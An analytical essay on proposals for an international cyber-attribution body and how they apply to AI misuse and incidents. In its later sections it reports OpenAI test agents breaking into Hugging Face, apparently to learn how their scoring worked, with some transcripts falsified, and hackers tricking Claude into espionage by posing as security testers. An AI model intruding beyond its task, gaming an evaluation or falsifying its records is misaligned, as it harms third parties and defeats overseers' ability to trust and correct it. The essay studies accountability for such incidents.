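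Weak demand is the best documented reason. Participants in Shany and Schmitt's workshops said states were unlikely to want a body they had little influence over, especially when they could hire private companies to do similar work. Many also complained that none of the proposals clearly identified who would use the new organisation, and for what. This was a serious gap in RAND's design, because the Consortium could not open a case until a victim asked it to.

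Security firms had little reason to join either. Grindal and colleagues ask why companies whose forensic skills match or exceed those of most states would work for a single attribution organisation, and suppose that it would have to pay them. They examined 82 state-sponsored incidents from 2016 to early 2018, drawn from a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations:

| Who publicly attributed the incident | Incidents |
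|---|---|
| Private actors only | 48 |
| Governments only | 15 |
| Both | 7 |
| Nobody | 12 |

The private actors include news organisations, so the 48 are not all the work of security firms. Still, security firms were already often publishing attributions under their own names. Eichensehr points out in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that accusing a government brings a firm publicity and shows off its skill. In the Consortium, a firm would have had to share the credit with rivals and wait for them to agree. The Internet Governance Project listed as an advantage of the Zurich plan that no new organisation could take credit for its members' work, which suggests that credit was a real concern.

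Rival security firms do sometimes cooperate. Some worked together on the Sony malware, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike have matched their names for hacking groups. There is no record of a firm refusing to join the Consortium, so rivalry is a plausible but undocumented reason that no such body was created.

Eichensehr expected that any new body would need a lot of money to get started and would probably remain short of it. But the CyberPeace Institute found three wealthy sponsors within two years of the RAND study, which makes it hard to believe that no money was available for independent work on cyberattacks. Those sponsors might not have funded an attribution body, however, because being associated with one would have been riskier.

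Victims are known to be reluctant to open their networks. Timo Steffens, who was about to publish a book on attribution, told the Internet Governance Project's 2020 workshop that investigations of individual incidents depend on data such as the victim's network records, which are usually confidential or sensitive. Victims may also have a financial reason to avoid a public finding. In their 2022 joint study with colleagues, Ariel Levite and June Lee suggest that insurers might refuse to pay for an attack by a foreign state on the grounds that it was an act of war.

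Some victims do cooperate with outside investigators. The US Democratic National Committee hired CrowdStrike after hackers broke into its network in 2016, and CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russia. But hiring one firm is a smaller step than opening a network to the Consortium, whose members might have included Huawei, Kaspersky and the victim's own competitors. The Consortium never opened, so no victim had to decide whether to give it access.

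There is much less evidence that legal exposure mattered. The issue comes up in two reader comments under the Internet Governance Project's post on the RAND study. One reader thought the body would need legal immunity, like the Red Cross has in Switzerland. The other thought RAND was naive to exclude governments, because only they can force people to hand over evidence and punish them for lying. An accused company might well sue a private body, but security firms have been publicly accusing governments since 2013 despite that risk.

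The lack of government intelligence would have made the Consortium less useful, but it would not have prevented anyone from founding it. Mandiant's APT1 report is one of RAND's examples of private investigators managing without such intelligence, but Eichensehr cites reporting that the US government gave Mandiant some of the information in it, which weakens the example.

Private investigators can also name a state by building on earlier findings. Steffens pointed out that those who attributed the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks assigned the malware to hacking groups that others had already linked to North Korea and Russia, without looking for new evidence about the country. The Consortium could have done the same, but it would have inherited any mistakes in the earlier work, which is the sort of problem it was supposed to fix.

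### Is one body better than many?

Eichensehr thinks the existing system, in which governments, companies and researchers all make their own attributions, is better than its reputation. Her main example is the hack of the Democratic National Committee. CrowdStrike blamed Russia in June 2016, and other firms soon agreed. The US government followed in October, and American prosecutors charged Russian intelligence officers in July 2018. Britain, Australia and New Zealand added their own attributions in October 2018.

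Each attributor announced its findings when it was ready, so network defenders did not have to wait for the slowest. A single body that needed its members to agree might have taken much longer. Separate attributors also cover more cases, including spying on human rights activists, which governments seldom expose, and they can check each other's work. They may also persuade different audiences, since a sceptical engineer may believe a detailed company report, while a foreign ministry may give more weight to another government's findings.

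The checking is useful only if the attributors reach their conclusions independently. Eichensehr concedes that governments' joint attributions have come mainly from the United States, its closest intelligence partners and a few other allies, and that they often rely on shared intelligence. If five governments repeat one agency's finding, a doubter should not find it much more persuasive than if the agency had reported it alone. Eichensehr would like a wider range of countries and companies to take part, which would require governments to share intelligence more widely than they do now.

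Eichensehr does not oppose an international body, and told the 2020 workshop that one might bring clarity, as long as it supplemented the present system. Shany and Schmitt also want a body that complements existing attributors. They differ from her mainly in how much they think the present system leaves out, and they identify three groups that would benefit from a new body:

- **States with weak cyber capabilities.** They may depend heavily on computers but lack the forensic skills or intelligence to investigate an attack. If they rely on an ally or a security firm, the accused can dismiss the finding as biased or profit-driven.
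- **States that want others to join them in condemning an attack.** Other governments would find it easier to support an accusation that independent experts had endorsed.
- **Organisations that impose sanctions, such as the EU.** Its cyber sanctions can freeze people's assets and restrict their travel, so courts may want to see the evidence. Yet the rules set no standard of proof for adding someone to the list, and do not oblige the member state that proposes a name to share its intelligence with the others.

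The case for the third group is a little doubtful, because the EU insists on leaving attribution to its members. The case for the first group is stronger, because a country that cannot investigate an attack itself gains little from a system in which many others can, unless one of them takes an interest in that attack.

States with weak attribution capabilities are badly placed to create an independent attribution body. They have little intelligence or money to contribute, and they cannot make the major powers cooperate. The governments and companies that could have built it already had their own ways of finding out who had attacked them.

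## Attributing AI misuse and AI incidents: what carries over from the cyber designs

Few writers on AI governance, if any, seem to have taken up the RAND or Microsoft proposals. Even the closest scheme, a 2026 proposal for attributing attacks by autonomous cyber weapons, cites neither. AI governance has similar proposals of its own, and they face many of the same problems with evidence and trust.

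In AI misuse, a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, even if nobody intended it. Responsibility may lie with the developer that built the model or the operator that ran it.

### Parallel proposals

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. He took the IAEA as his model, as the Atlantic Council and Microsoft had. The agency would mainly police bans on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on AI systems that might be impossible to contain.

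For attribution, Chesterman's more important rule is that states must stop anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft in flight. He thinks a register of AI systems would be unworkable because it might have to list every computer program. Instead, a system could announce itself or carry a digital signature that nobody may remove.

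None of the cyber designs has anything like this. RAND's investigators would work with whatever traces the attacker had left, whereas Chesterman wants a trace put in place beforehand. He accepts that people planning an attack will strip it out, and says the agency's rules would need backing from a forensic capability that could identify whoever was behind a "rogue" system, though he thinks this may be impossible. Failing that, the agency could be a clearinghouse for information, much as the IAEA has kept a database since 1995 to help trace nuclear material that has escaped official control. States resisted a database of all nuclear materials, partly because they feared being blamed if terrorists used theirs. AI companies might well resist traceable models for the same reason.

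Tracing a system to a company would not automatically make the company's government responsible. Chesterman explains that a state answers for AI systems its own agencies use, even if the systems exceed their instructions. For private systems, the state usually has to show only that it took reasonable care to prevent harm to other countries.

The Paris Peace Forum is a French non-profit that brings governments and companies together. Its report *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) recommends checking whether existing cyber rules can cover AI-driven attacks before writing new ones. Rice and Lindsey Curtet want developers to be open about breaches and misuse, and they favour mandatory reporting. They also argue that recent threat intelligence shows hostile uses of AI can be tracked. The report, which Microsoft helped to fund and write, covers only deliberate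 misuse, not malfunctions.

In 2026 the Forum started a network to pool evidence on AI cyber threats, again with Microsoft among its members. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* says the network focuses on attackers' capabilities "rather than isolated incidents". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes an information-sharing centre for AI security, with joint response plans and common ways to classify incidents. Like the CyberPeace Institute, such organisations could give an investigator evidence, but naming culprits is not their main purpose.

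*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) divides attribution into three separate findings: which state's system carried out an attack, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. This is close to Lin's distinction between the machine, the person and the responsible party, except that an autonomous system may choose its own actions after deployment.

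The paper tries the scheme on three older operations. It considers the first question resolved for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage, largely because of an American indictment of six GRU officers. It calls the technical evidence on Stuxnet strong. The evidence on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, is weak because the intruders avoided leaving a distinctive fingerprint. The public record does not show who authorised the deployment or who commanded it in any of the three cases, so it is odd that the paper describes legal attribution as "eventually resolvable" in two of them. Stuxnet and NotPetya were conventional malware, so they are a limited test of a scheme for AI.

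Malik and colleagues propose requiring governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. This would at least create a record of who deployed it. But they found that at most one of the six national oversight bodies they compared could lawfully receive such a notice today.

### Anthropic accuses a Chinese group

In mid-September 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude Code tool to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The hackers persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical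 work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The 13-page report gives no grounds for blaming China. It also contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical details such as internet addresses and malware signatures that let other defenders look for the same attacker.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the grounds for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets were what he would expect China's Ministry of State Security to choose. The users mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said that there was other evidence he could not reveal, and that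 Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had agreements with it.

Much like the FBI's 2014 case against North Korea, this case depends on earlier attributions and on evidence that outsiders can't see. The working hours are new evidence, since they come from Anthropic's own logs, but anyone who wanted to look like a Chinese official could keep the same hours.

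The reactions to the report were also familiar from cyber attribution. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was strange for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model when they could build something privately, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The choice of an American model would also fit a false flag, though nobody has produced evidence of one. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

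American politicians were more willing to accept the finding. Within two weeks, leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated Anthropic's "high confidence" judgment in letters calling the company to a hearing. An article in SC Media pointed out that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the judgment.

A body like RAND's Consortium would have improved on this by publishing its reasons and explaining what "high confidence" meant. But it might never have received the case, because its victims-only rule would have required one of the 30 targets to come forward, and Anthropic named none of them.

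Anthropic has since become more open. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for an espionage campaign that the company links to Russia. It describes the targets, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and a Russian-speaking operator, and says the attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Outsiders can check at least some of this information.

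### What a developer's logs can show

In an ordinary cyberattack, the best evidence is often on the victim's computers. But when attackers use a model that runs on a company's servers, that company has logs of what they asked for and which account they used. The victim sees what an AI agent does but not whose account is behind it, while the company sees the account but not what the agent does to the outside world. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this an observability gap.

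The researchers propose planting a "canary" where the agent will read it. The simplest canary is a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference number in a support message. An authorised investigator then asks the company to search a narrow period of its logs for that string and identify the account. Because a careful attacker might rewrite incoming text to remove odd strings, the researchers also use canaries based on the meaning of the content, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. The attacker can't remove these without also removing information the agent needs. The researchers report near-perfect detection with the simple canaries when nobody tried to evade them, and say the second kind remained effective against attempts at evasion.

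An attribution body could be the authorised investigator in this arrangement, but it would still identify only an account, not necessarily the person using it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account holder there is like Karen, the 84-year-old in Lin's example whose computer somebody else used.

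Openly released models are a larger gap. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one and run it privately, so no outside company has logs of its use. Chocron and colleagues exclude such cases from their method, arguing that even malicious operators tend to prefer hosted models because they are easier to use and more capable. That may be true of most criminals, but a state with a lot to hide has more reason to accept the inconvenience.

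Without logs, investigators have to fall back on the traces on the victim's network, and AI may make those less useful. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so there was little custom malware to compare with earlier attacks. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that different groups' techniques will converge as they all adopt AI agents. Anthropic's investigators have already stopped treating sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that an attacker could tell an AI to write code in the style of a known group, which would make false flags easier. But AI might also help investigators spot similarities that people miss, and it doesn't hide a motive or a trail of money.

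### The break-in at Hugging Face

Chocron and colleagues assume that the company holding the logs is honest. That assumption is harder to rely on when the company is itself under suspicion.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its test. Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible company from the attack traffic. OpenAI's responsibility became clear only when the two investigations connected.

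OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, and it acknowledged that they had carried out the break-in. In Malik and colleagues' terms, it is clear whose system acted and who deployed it, but nobody seems to have commanded the break-in. The remaining question was why the agents did it.

The evaluation non-profit METR had called for investigations of this kind soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents and, for the worst ones, to examine the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do the work, or at least review it.

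OpenAI then let three researchers in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending a total of six days on the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They were investigating about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so they can hardly have read everything closely.

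OpenAI also decided which events counted as part of the incident. Greenblatt's post of the same title (2026) says OpenAI defined the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues focused mostly on that week, although OpenAI had described related incidents during training and a later compromise of its own systems. The training incidents might have helped explain where the behaviour came from.

OpenAI could also redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but the FBI and Anthropic offered less assurance about the evidence they withheld.

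The investigation did change the explanation. OpenAI had first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not remove the motive.

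noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined were falsified. An investigator therefore can't treat even a developer's internal records as a plain account of what happened, any more than a cyber investigator can trust a timestamp.

Hugging Face, as the victim, could have taken this case to RAND's Consortium. The Consortium could then have studied Hugging Face's servers, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to see the records that explained the agents' behaviour. AI incidents are easier to investigate than state hacking in this respect, because OpenAI gave access to its records and a hostile intelligence service never would. However, OpenAI was the suspect, and it set the terms of that access.

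Evaluators placed inside a company in advance would not have to negotiate access after an incident, as RAND's investigators would have had to do each time. The company could still weaken their report through redactions, which could have some of the effect of a veto if they removed the evidence for an unwelcome finding. A statement about whether the redactions affected the conclusions, like the one in the Hugging Face report, would be a useful safeguard. The evaluators could also see only the companies that admitted them, so they would have only part of the evidence if an attacker used several companies' models or one that anybody can download.

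In some AI incidents, it isn't obvious whether AI caused the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, begin their test for whether an incident needs international attention by asking whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence. When they applied the test to psychological harm among chatbot users, they couldn't tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI, so they had to group many cases together. RAND's design has no equivalent step because, in the incidents it covers, it is already clear that a hack took place.

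### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The developers named include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (AP, 2026). The agencies said the distillation had been going on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

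The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese firms. China's foreign ministry answered that month that there was no evidence, according to *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026).

By September the American accusations were more detailed. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the advisory named six firms, linked particular models to each and described how they had routed their requests. The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded but did not address the details. Moonshot declined to comment, according to Nukta. The facts are still formally in dispute, because China rejected the accusation as a whole and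 silence is not an admission.

An attribution body could help with these allegations. The American developers are the alleged victims and hold the logs, so they could bring a case and supply much of the evidence. They also compete with the accused firms, which is a good reason to have someone else check their work. Investigators could test whether particular accounts belonged to particular firms. Establishing what the Chinese government knew would be harder, and knowing about the activity is a much weaker charge than ordering it.

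The lack of agreed rules is the bigger obstacle. Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, although a developer's terms of service may forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Microsoft wanted an attribution body to show who had broken agreed norms, but the two governments have no agreed norm on distillation. Nukta reports that in July Beijing accused American firms of using Chinese examples to train their own models. An attribution body could find both sides' accusations true without settling whether either side had done anything wrong.
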